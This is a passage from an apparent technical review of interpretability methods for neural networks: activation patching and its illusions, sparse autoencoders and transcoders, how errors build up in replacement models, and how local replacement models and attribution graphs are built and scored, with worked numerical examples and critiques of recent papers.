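Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the smaller model, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. This is plausible, but they averaged the results over layers, which could hide one layer that matters a lot. Attention in the remaining layers may also have been enough for recovery.

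### Patching through an unused pathway

Researchers sometimes patch only the direction within an activation that they think represents a particular variable. The patch can produce the predicted effect even if the model never uses that direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the right answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real prompt, but a later layer would add any other value to the logit of "Mary". Another part of the network determines which name the model outputs.

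A researcher now takes the activation for "John", (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of the activation for "Mary", (1, 0). The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so "Mary" becomes more likely, as predicted, but through a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Replacing the whole activation exposes it, because (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0), the second number stays at 0, and the output doesn't change. A researcher should suspect an illusion when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the entire vector. Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the illusion, because the patch works on those too.

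### When a patch does nothing

A patch can fail even when the information is present. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carries in addition problems. For example, 23 + 14 = 37 has no carry into the tens column, while 28 + 19 = 47 has one. Transferring only the carry from the second problem to the first should make the model answer 47 instead of 37.

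Dalton used two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from an early stage of its training to follow instructions and one from the end. Probes at the end of the prompt identified incoming carries with average accuracies of 71% and 74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The activations therefore contained some information about the carries. He then tried to change them in three ways:

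| Method | Result for the early version | Result for the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one activation along the probe's direction | No clear difference from random directions | No clear difference from random directions |
| Swapping a learned subspace | Predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases | Predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases |
| Replacing eight tokens' activations at layer 27 | Predicted answer in none of 64 cases | Predicted answer in none of 64 cases |

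The subspaces covered about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so they were large enough to hold a carry. But the model could have stored the carry at other positions, in other layers, or in a form that a linear method can't isolate. It may also not use carries the way people do. Dalton says he can't tell from his results whether one of these explanations is right or the patch was badly chosen.

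There are some signs that the patches had an effect. In a small exploratory test on 15 pairs of solutions that the models had written themselves, replacing activations at layer 27 raised the odds of the predicted digit relative to the original digit by about a third, but this did not reliably change the complete answer.

A test can also miss an effect when the same information appears in more than one place. In another experiment, Dalton blocked the model from attending to the sentence in its written reasoning where it applied a carry. This disrupted the answer barely more than blocking a random sentence. When he also blocked the sentence just before, which usually contained the same carry, the final version of the model made clearly more mistakes than with two random sentences blocked. Perhaps the model could recover the carry from either sentence. But blocking both also disrupted other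 digits, so Dalton doesn't attribute the effect to the missing carry alone.

Every test of this kind assumes that a variable in the explanation, such as a carry, corresponds to particular activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal theory of such correspondences. But the theory doesn't specify which ones to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong ones can miss real causal structure. Dalton's results count against the claim that his particular directions and patches control the carry, but not against the claim that the model uses carries.

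### Controls for a replay test

A sound test needs more than a patch and a before-and-after comparison:

1. Before patching, write down which outputs should change and which should stay the same. Dalton required every other digit of the answer to remain correct, so a patch that merely confused the model would not have counted as a success.
2. Replace the activation with itself, and with one from a prompt that should make no difference according to the explanation. Neither should move the result beyond the noise floor.
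3. Make equally large changes in random directions, or patch random components of the same type. If these work just as well, the explanation has gained no support.
4. Patch in both directions, from the original run to the altered one and the reverse, to find components that have backups.
5. Test prompts that played no part in choosing the component, and report the spread of results as well as the average.
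6. Measure the effect with later components held at their recorded values and again with those components free to respond.
7. When patching a direction or subspace, patch the whole activation too.
8. If nothing happens, use the same code to replace the residual stream at every position after one layer. This must restore 100% of the effect, so a lower score means that the code has a bug.

### Training a model to predict the result

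Running all these patches takes time. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict what a patch will do. They took prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and patched in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The predicting model, called the explainer, received the prompt, the location of the patch and the new activation. It had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what.

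In the main experiment, the researchers patched activations in Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got 64% of the predictions exactly right, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen3-8B without this training. The researchers see the 10-point gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations, meaning that it can learn to explain them better than another model can. But Llama's 54% shows that an explainer can reach most of that accuracy without such access. The researchers also acknowledge that the trained copy is no longer the same model as the one it describes.

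To limit the input to one vector, the researchers made each patch by averaging the new activations over a quarter of the layers and inserting the average into each of those layers. The model is unlikely to produce such a state naturally, so the explainer may have learned to predict the effects of an artificial intervention.

An explainer that is wrong about a third of the time can help choose which patches to try, but it can't replace running them. There is little reason to use an explainer for a single patch, because generating the prediction takes at least one run of an equally large model, and running the patch gives the actual answer.

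## How well can sparse features stand in for recorded activations?

Patching an activation can show that it matters, but not what the thousands of numbers in it represent. Looking at individual neurons often doesn't help, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

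Suppose a network stores two nonnegative features in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only one feature is active at a time, ReLU(h) gives exactly f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives exactly f₂. But if both are active, say f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 2, then h = 1 and the same readout gives 1 and 0. So the scheme works well when the features are rarely active together. For two features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU readout loses less and less of the variance as the features become rarer, while every linear readout loses at least half.

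Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to undo this compression by giving each feature its own number.

### The equations

An SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the recorded activation and z contains one number per feature, most of them zero. Each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder, which determines how active the feature is. Each column of W_dec is its decoder, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. A common training objective is to minimise

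‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Developers often fix the decoders' length at 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by halving every z and doubling every decoder.

A transcoder uses the same two equations, but x is an MLP's input, and the second equation gives ŷ, a prediction of the MLP's output. The squared error is then ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖².

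As a small example, suppose an SAE has three features and reconstructs activations of two numbers. Its decoders are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), its encoders are the same, and it keeps only the highest-scoring feature. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches exactly. For (3, 3), the highest score is 4.2, so the reconstruction is (2.52, 3.36), a distance of 0.6 from the activation.

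SAEs and transcoders that keep a fixed number of features in this way are called TopK. Another design, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], with 49,152 features for activations of 3,072 numbers. One transcoder, in layer 6, had 138 active features on average and left 28% of the variance in the MLP output unexplained. They also trained SAEs of the same design on the MLP outputs. At equal numbers of active features, the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly smaller, even though a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE reconstructs the output from the output itself.

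### Splicing a reconstruction into the model

To test whether the part lost in reconstruction affects the model's predictions, researchers replace x with its reconstruction x̂ during a forward pass (or, for a transcoder, replace the MLP's output with ŷ). They then compare the resulting predictions with the original ones.

A popular score for this test is "loss recovered". The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose it is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the reconstruction, and 10.0 with the activation set to zero. The score is

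(10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 97%

The model has become clearly worse despite the high score. A rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by 18%. The score is high mostly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. If the researcher used mean ablation instead and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same SAE would score (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0) = 90%. It is better to report the three losses themselves.

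The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. If the original model gives three tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss is the same whenever the first token is correct. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42, so it reflects the change.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Sparse features can closely approximate the original activations (a low fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU) or closely preserve the model's predictions when substituted for them (a low KL divergence). In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call these reconstruction and replacement, and ask whether transcoders are better at either than the model's own neurons.

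In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs respond to different inputs, so they count each neuron as two features. To make the neurons sparse, they keep only the 32 to 128 strongest at each token and set the rest to zero. The MLP's own output matrix then turns the remaining activations into an output vector y.

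*Circuit Tracing* had reported that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, and the FVU of the pruned neurons was even above 1, worse than always guessing the mean. They then added a linear correction to each layer:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

W_recon is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix that starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing. It was trained for 10,000 steps to reduce both the FVU at each layer and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a substantially higher FVU. The pattern was the same in the other models tested.

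The correction changes the direction in which each neuron writes but not when the neuron is active, so the neurons remain usable as an explanation. But it makes the comparison uneven, because it is trained directly on the KL divergence, the measure Shabalin and Piotrowski then use to compare neurons and transcoders. They evaluated the transcoders on the same kind of text but describe no equivalent correction for them. A transcoder with its own trained W_recon might do as well or better. The experiment therefore shows that neurons make a good replacement after a correction that takes fairly little compute, but it doesn't show that they are better than transcoder features under equal conditions.

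A comparison among the neuron versions doesn't have this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, and then a small separate correction for each neuron. These terms lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence, which is good evidence that a better reconstruction doesn't always make a better replacement. In the main text, they claim only that the extra terms close some of the gap with the transcoders. In the appendix, they write that the transcoders' FVU lies between the neurons' values with and without the direct path, so neurons with this path should beat the transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski also conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but it depends partly on the uneven comparison.

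A low FVU also doesn't mean the stand-in has the same parts as the original. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLPs to imitate one MLP of Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same width had an FVU of 0.023, and 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. A copy with an eighth of the neurons had an FVU of 0.152, still fairly low, but fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close match.

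### Whether the stand-in responds like the MLP

An MLP and its transcoder can give the same outputs on all real data and still respond differently when an input is changed, as can the programs Y = A or B and Y = B. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, the MLP might return x₁ and the transcoder x₂, and their outputs would differ if only one of those inputs were changed.

This difference appears in the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Here the Jacobian is (1, 0) for the MLP and (0, 1) for the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare Jacobians by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, as in this example.

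On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. In the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders tested this way, pruned neurons without any trained correction scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

Nearly all of the transcoder's similarity came from neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the features but 64% of the times a feature was active. In layer 22, neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's similarity of 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

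A Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the transcoders respond correctly to large ones, such as when a researcher sets a feature to zero or multiplies it by five. But if a transcoder responds wrongly to small changes, there is little reason to trust its response to large ones.

### Whether training finds the same features twice

If a transcoder discovers real parts of a computation, training it again from different random numbers should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run:

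| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among these |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000, TopK | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000, TopK | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million, TopK | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |
| 262,000, JumpReLU | 67,000 | At most 13,000 (19%) |

Enlarging the TopK transcoder from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 features that appeared in both runs. The total of 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for each sign.

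By contrast, about a quarter of the JumpReLU features appeared in both runs, and most of these were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave the explanation to future work, but the result contradicts their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. That claim is true at best of their TopK transcoders. The exception is important because most of the published transcoders they examined use JumpReLU.

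The TopK features that didn't match a neuron had often barely moved from their random starting values during training. The median cosine similarity between their encoders and those starting values was 0.48, compared with about zero for neuron features. Shi and colleagues also checked a JumpReLU transcoder, where most active features had moved a lot. They cite related work in which SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

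A feature that matches no neuron can still matter. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a published transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same output directions. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output direction and 24 did not. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output:

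| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 features artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so they seem to affect accuracy once the others are gone. Removing components one at a time is similarly misleading in GPT-2 small because of its backup heads.

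### What the missing part contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE misses "dark matter". If this error were random noise, it would usually do little harm. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 in any given direction. But if the SAE drops a feature that a later layer uses, an error of the same length can point entirely in that feature's direction. Its component there is then 1, which is 64 times as large, even though both errors add the same amount to the FVU.

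To test whether the later layers are unusually sensitive to the direction of an SAE's error, a researcher can add a random vector of the same length as the error to the original activation and finish the forward pass. The layers are unusually sensitive to that direction if the SAE's reconstruction causes a larger KL divergence than the random vector does.

A random vector can easily do less damage than the SAE's error, though, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers probably make more use of the directions that vary most. A fairer control is to take the difference between two recorded activations, scale it to the length of the SAE's error, and add it in place of the random vector. If this does as much damage as the reconstruction, the error is no worse than an ordinary change of the same size.

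Part of the error can also be systematic. For example, the penalty on active features makes an SAE underestimate them. With one feature, a decoder of length 1 and a true value of x, training chooses the estimate z that minimises (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2. If λ = 1, a value of 5 becomes 4.5, and adding 0.5 whenever the feature is active corrects the error. More generally, a researcher can train a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. The part it predicts is a linear function of the activation, so explaining it may not require new features.

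The direct path in the neuron experiment did something similar, because it restored whatever a linear map could predict from the MLP's input. It lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence, so the predictable error remaining after the first correction apparently had little effect on the output. This result is for pruned neurons, and SAE errors may behave differently.

Very specific features may also account for part of the error. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". For each pair, they chose the best single feature from the first six layers and checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated that feature most. It did for 75.6% of the pairs when they used a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and for almost none when they used the neurons.

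On this evidence, pruning an MLP to single neurons misses something that transcoders capture, but the result depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, one training method gave 21.7% and a plain TopK transcoder gave 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as separate features. A transcoder may learn them simply because they are common in the training text and help it predict the MLP's output.

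### How errors build up across layers

When a researcher substitutes one reconstruction, the SAE or transcoder receives a normal input, and the original layers above it may correct some of the error. If she replaces the MLP in every layer with a transcoder, only the first transcoder receives a normal input. Each later one adds its own error to an input that already contains the errors of all the transcoders below it, and that input may be unlike any it received in training.

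As a simple model, suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by a factor a and adds a new error of size 1, always in the same direction. After 16 layers, the total is 8.1 if a = 0.9, 16 if a = 1, and 35.9 if a = 1.1. If a = 1 but the new errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is only about 4. So even if we know the error of every transcoder on its own, we can't tell how good the complete replacement will be without running it.

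The result also depends on how much of the model the researcher leaves unchanged. In a typical replacement, attention still uses its original weights, but it receives slightly wrong vectors and may attend to different tokens. Some methods avoid this by fixing the attention patterns at their recorded values, or by adding each transcoder's recorded error back. Such a replacement can match the original output on the recorded prompt even if the transcoders are poor.

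### Replacing 32 MLPs in an image model

Mazur and colleagues ran this kind of test without adding any errors back. FLUX.1[schnell] turns noise into an image in four steps, each running the whole network on the previous step's result. The first 19 of its 57 blocks have one MLP for the image and another for the text. The researchers replaced all 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks and left the attention, the normalisation and the other 41 blocks unchanged.

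Individually, the image transcoders missed between 4% and 30% of the variance, and the text transcoders missed between 0.1% and 1.1%. To measure the combined effect, Mazur and colleagues compared the final latents, the arrays of numbers that the software decodes into pixels, on a fixed set of 512 prompts with images of 512 × 512 pixels. The average cosine similarity between the original and replacement latents was 0.784.

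At a similarity of 0.784, the replacement's latent misses 1 − 0.784² = 39% of the original's squared length, even after the best possible rescaling. In the ten examples Mazur and colleagues show, the replacement kept the general composition, object positions and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. They conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for studying circuits. That seems reasonable for questions about what is in the picture, but less so for questions about fine detail.

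The researchers compared the replacement only with the original. The 0.784 would be easier to interpret if they had also measured how similar the latents of two unrelated images are when both start from the same noise. If unrelated images scored 0.6, for example, 0.784 would be less impressive.

A separate check shows how much a small error can grow over the four steps. This time they added the recorded errors back, so that only rounding differences should remain, and used the modified network for one step at a time. The average similarity was 1.0000 when they modified the last step, but 0.985 when they modified the first, because the three later steps amplified the rounding differences. The drop to 0.784 in the main result is far larger than rounding alone would explain.

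### Top-token agreement in a small language model

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model. They replaced every MLP with a transcoder and got a "top-1 fidelity" of 98.7%, which normally means that the replacement model ranked the same token first as the original in 98.7% of cases.

They were studying software that lets a chatbot remember facts about its users. The model first extracts facts from a conversation, then decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and later uses them to answer questions. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% when they discuss the extraction and answering steps, but their main text doesn't specify which prompts it covers or whether the replacement included recorded errors. If the errors were included, near-perfect agreement would follow from the construction,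 and we would learn almost nothing about the transcoders from it. It would be a mistake to quote the number as the replacement's accuracy on ordinary text.

Agreement on the top token is also easy when the answer is nearly certain. The prompts in this study end with the start of a structured answer, and the model has only four options in the step that decides what to do with a fact. If the original gives one option a probability of 0.95 and the replacement gives it 0.6, they still agree on the top token despite a considerable KL divergence.

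Small disagreements matter more in longer answers. If each token independently has a 98.7% chance of matching, the chance that 50 tokens in a row match is 0.987⁵⁰, or 52%.

A close match also doesn't guarantee that the features will explain much. In the same 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues removed the ten features that seemed most important for extracting facts. This changed the probability of the model's chosen token by only 0.4 percentage points more than removing random features from the same layers. The difference was 1.2 points for answering questions and 26 points for deciding what to do with a fact. The first two differences are within the margin of error. The replacement may still have been accurate on all three tasks, with the first two depending on many more than ten features.

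## How can an attribution graph match the model exactly and leave part of it unexplained?

When transcoders replace every MLP in a model, their errors build up from layer to layer. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features) for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the next token was obvious. To explain a particular answer, Anthropic's researchers want a stand-in that reliably gives it, so they store the transcoder's errors on the prompt and add them back. The result is called a local replacement model, and an attribution graph maps how its parts affect one another.

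### Building the local replacement model

The construction takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, record the MLP's input x and output y, together with the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
2. Give each recorded x to the transcoder, which predicts ŷ, and store the error e = y − ŷ.
3. Replace every MLP with the transcoder, and add the stored e to its output as a constant.
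4. Hold the attention weights and the divisors at their recorded values.

To see why the output matches, suppose that the residual stream entering some layer is correct at every position. Attention then gives its recorded output, so the transcoder receives the recorded x and returns ŷ. Adding the stored error gives

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

which is what the MLP produced in the original run. The residual stream entering the next layer is therefore correct as well. Since both models start from the same embeddings, this holds for every layer up to the logits. (In a cross-layer transcoder, ŷ also includes contributions from features in earlier layers, but those features receive their recorded inputs too.)

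This argument works for any transcoder, however bad. Suppose an MLP computes x², and the recorded input is 3. Here are three possible transcoders, each with its error added back:

| Transcoder | Stored error | Corrected output for x = 3 | Corrected output for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x − 9 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| 2x | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Always 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| None (the original MLP) | – | 9 | 16 |

All three match at 3, including the one that ignores its input, but none matches at 4. In general, the stored error is right for another input only if the transcoder happens to make the same error there. On a different prompt, the recorded attention weights would also be wrong, and a longer prompt would have positions with no stored errors. The researcher would have to record everything again, and the new local replacement model would match the original model on the new prompt by construction.

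*Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope at that point, as 6x − 9 does here, while a local replacement model is guaranteed to match only the value. Real transcoders can have quite wrong slopes, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B.

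The match doesn't depend on holding attention and normalisation fixed, because recomputing them from the correct residual stream would give the recorded values anyway. They are held fixed to make the interactions between features linear.

### Where the edge weights come from

An attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the output logits. A feature active at two token positions counts as two nodes. An edge shows how much its source node directly contributes to its target node.

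With attention weights and divisors fixed, everything between two features is linear. The source feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. The residual stream carries this vector upwards, and attention heads may copy it to later positions. Finally, the target feature takes the dot product of what arrives with its encoder vector. The weight of the edge from source s to target t is therefore

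A(s→t) = a(s) × d(s)ᵀ J u(t)

where a(s) is the source's activation, d(s) its decoder, u(t) the target's encoder, and J a matrix that adds up all the routes through attention and the residual stream. Routes through other features are not included, because those features have edges of their own. For a cross-layer transcoder, the formula adds up the source's decoders for all the layers below the target.

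Suppose a feature at "France" has activation 3 and decoder (2, 1), so it adds (6, 3) to the residual stream. In a later layer, normalisation divides this by 3, giving (2, 1). An attention head swaps the two entries, giving (1, 2). The head's attention weight from "is" to "France" is 0.5, so (0.5, 1) arrives at "is". Another normalisation divides this by 2 before it reaches the target feature, giving (0.25, 0.5). If the target feature's encoder is (0, 4), the edge weight is 2.

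Suppose the target feature also receives 1 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error node, and there is no bias. Its input is then 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, exactly the value in the recorded run. The feature becomes active if its input exceeds its threshold, which is the only nonlinear step left in the model.

An error node contributes a fixed vector. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph contains no information about why the vector has that value. If the transcoder always returned zero, the graph would still match the model's output exactly, but it would have no features, and everything the MLPs contributed would come from error nodes.

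An ordinary attribution graph also leaves out features that stay inactive. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are normally suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why they were off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

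### A linear description without learned features

We can get an exact linear description of a run without training a transcoder. A ReLU multiplies each number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. Attention multiplies values by attention weights, and normalisation divides by a number. If we fix all these multipliers and divisors at their recorded values, the whole network becomes a linear function of the token embeddings, plus a constant if the model has bias terms.

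The small network from the TorchLens example returns 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 5 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the input (1, 2), x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the second hidden unit's multiplier is 0. The network is then equivalent to the linear function 2x₁ + 2x₂, which gives the correct output of 6. For the input (2, 1), the same function still gives 6, but the network gives 11 because x₁ − x₂ is now positive.

In a language model, this method gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the final vector. The only error is rounding, and there are no error nodes. But in a model with a width of 4,096, each matrix has almost 17 million entries, which combine the effects of every layer. A researcher can use them to see how much each token contributed, but not which intermediate steps the model took. An attribution graph separates those steps, but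 it has error nodes wherever the transcoder's output doesn't match the MLP's.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Because every local replacement model matches the output, researchers need another way to tell a good graph from a bad one. *Circuit Tracing* introduced two scores for how much of a graph consists of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definitions:

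- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the tokens to the logits entirely through features.
- The completeness score is the share of all nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens, not from errors. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

To calculate influence, the researcher takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the logit is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix

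B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

contains the influence of every node on every other. A covers paths with one edge, A² those with two, and so on.

Consider a graph with one logit, one feature, one token and two error nodes:

| Target | Source | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Feature | 0.8 |
| Logit | Error node 1 | 0.2 |
| Feature | Token | 0.5 |
| Feature | Error node 2 | 0.5 |

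The only path from the token to the logit goes through the feature, so the replacement score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other 0.6 starts at the error nodes.

For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the logit. Non-error nodes provide 0.8 of the logit's input and 0.5 of the feature's, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

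The replacement score is stricter than completeness because an error anywhere along a path counts against the whole path. If every node in a chain of five steps gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

This matters when comparing types of transcoder. For one prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports nearly the same completeness with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) as with separate transcoders for each layer (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. For another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives expected replacement scores of about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but shorter paths seem enough to explain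 the gap in replacement scores.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder combined into features in layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is less faithful, even though it has the better replacement score.

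Using absolute values can also make a graph look more complete than it is. Suppose a logit gets 10 from one feature, −10 from another and 1 from an error node. The features cancel, so the net input of 1 comes entirely from the error node. But in absolute terms the features contribute 20 of the 21 units, so 95% of the logit's input counts as explained.

Lower reconstruction error also doesn't always mean better scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compared graphs from three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 300 conversations. The "nested" kind had the best scores on both measures, even though its reconstruction error per token was slightly larger than an ordinary SAE's (0.167 compared with 0.162). The paper leaves the reason to future work.

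A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so people usually remove most of it before looking at it. The removed nodes then count as errors. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

An average can also obscure a gap where an explanation is most needed. The researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

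### Testing the graph by intervention

A high score means that features account for most of the graph. It doesn't show that the original model works the same way. To test that, a researcher has to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects agree with the graph.

*Circuit Tracing* uses constrained patching to change a feature. The researcher picks a range of layers, calculates what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and holds them at those values. The rest of the model then runs normally, except that attention weights stay at their recorded values.

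For example, on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the claim that the pathways are separate. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact answers. Replacing the 6 with another 9 would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

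They also ran broader tests on 20 prompts, removing every feature in turn and measuring the change in the features downstream. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank all the pairs in the same order. A feature's influence on the logits predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edges or its activation did.

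However, the method guarantees part of this agreement. A direct edge is the effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder through fixed attention. Changing the first feature in the original model, with attention fixed in the same way, sends the same change along the same route. If the patched range ends where the target feature reads its input, the experiment must confirm the edge. The researchers point out that the informative predictions are about indirect effects, for example that suppressing feature A weakens B, which in turn weakens C.

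The most demanding test made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting shifts in their activations. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the sizes of the shifts were about right and most of the error was in their direction.

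The discrepancies grew a lot over more layers, especially in the sizes of the changes. The researchers suspect that the fixed divisors are the cause. In the original model, a large change to the residual stream also increases the divisor, which shrinks the change. The local replacement model keeps the divisor fixed, so it doesn't shrink the change in this way.

These results make it reasonable to trust a graph for effects a few layers away and for the general direction of an effect, but not for the exact size of effects across many layers. Even the successful case studies make the graphs look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers usually changed groups of features together, often had to push their activations well below zero to get a clear effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

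### Editing a fact and keeping the old transcoder

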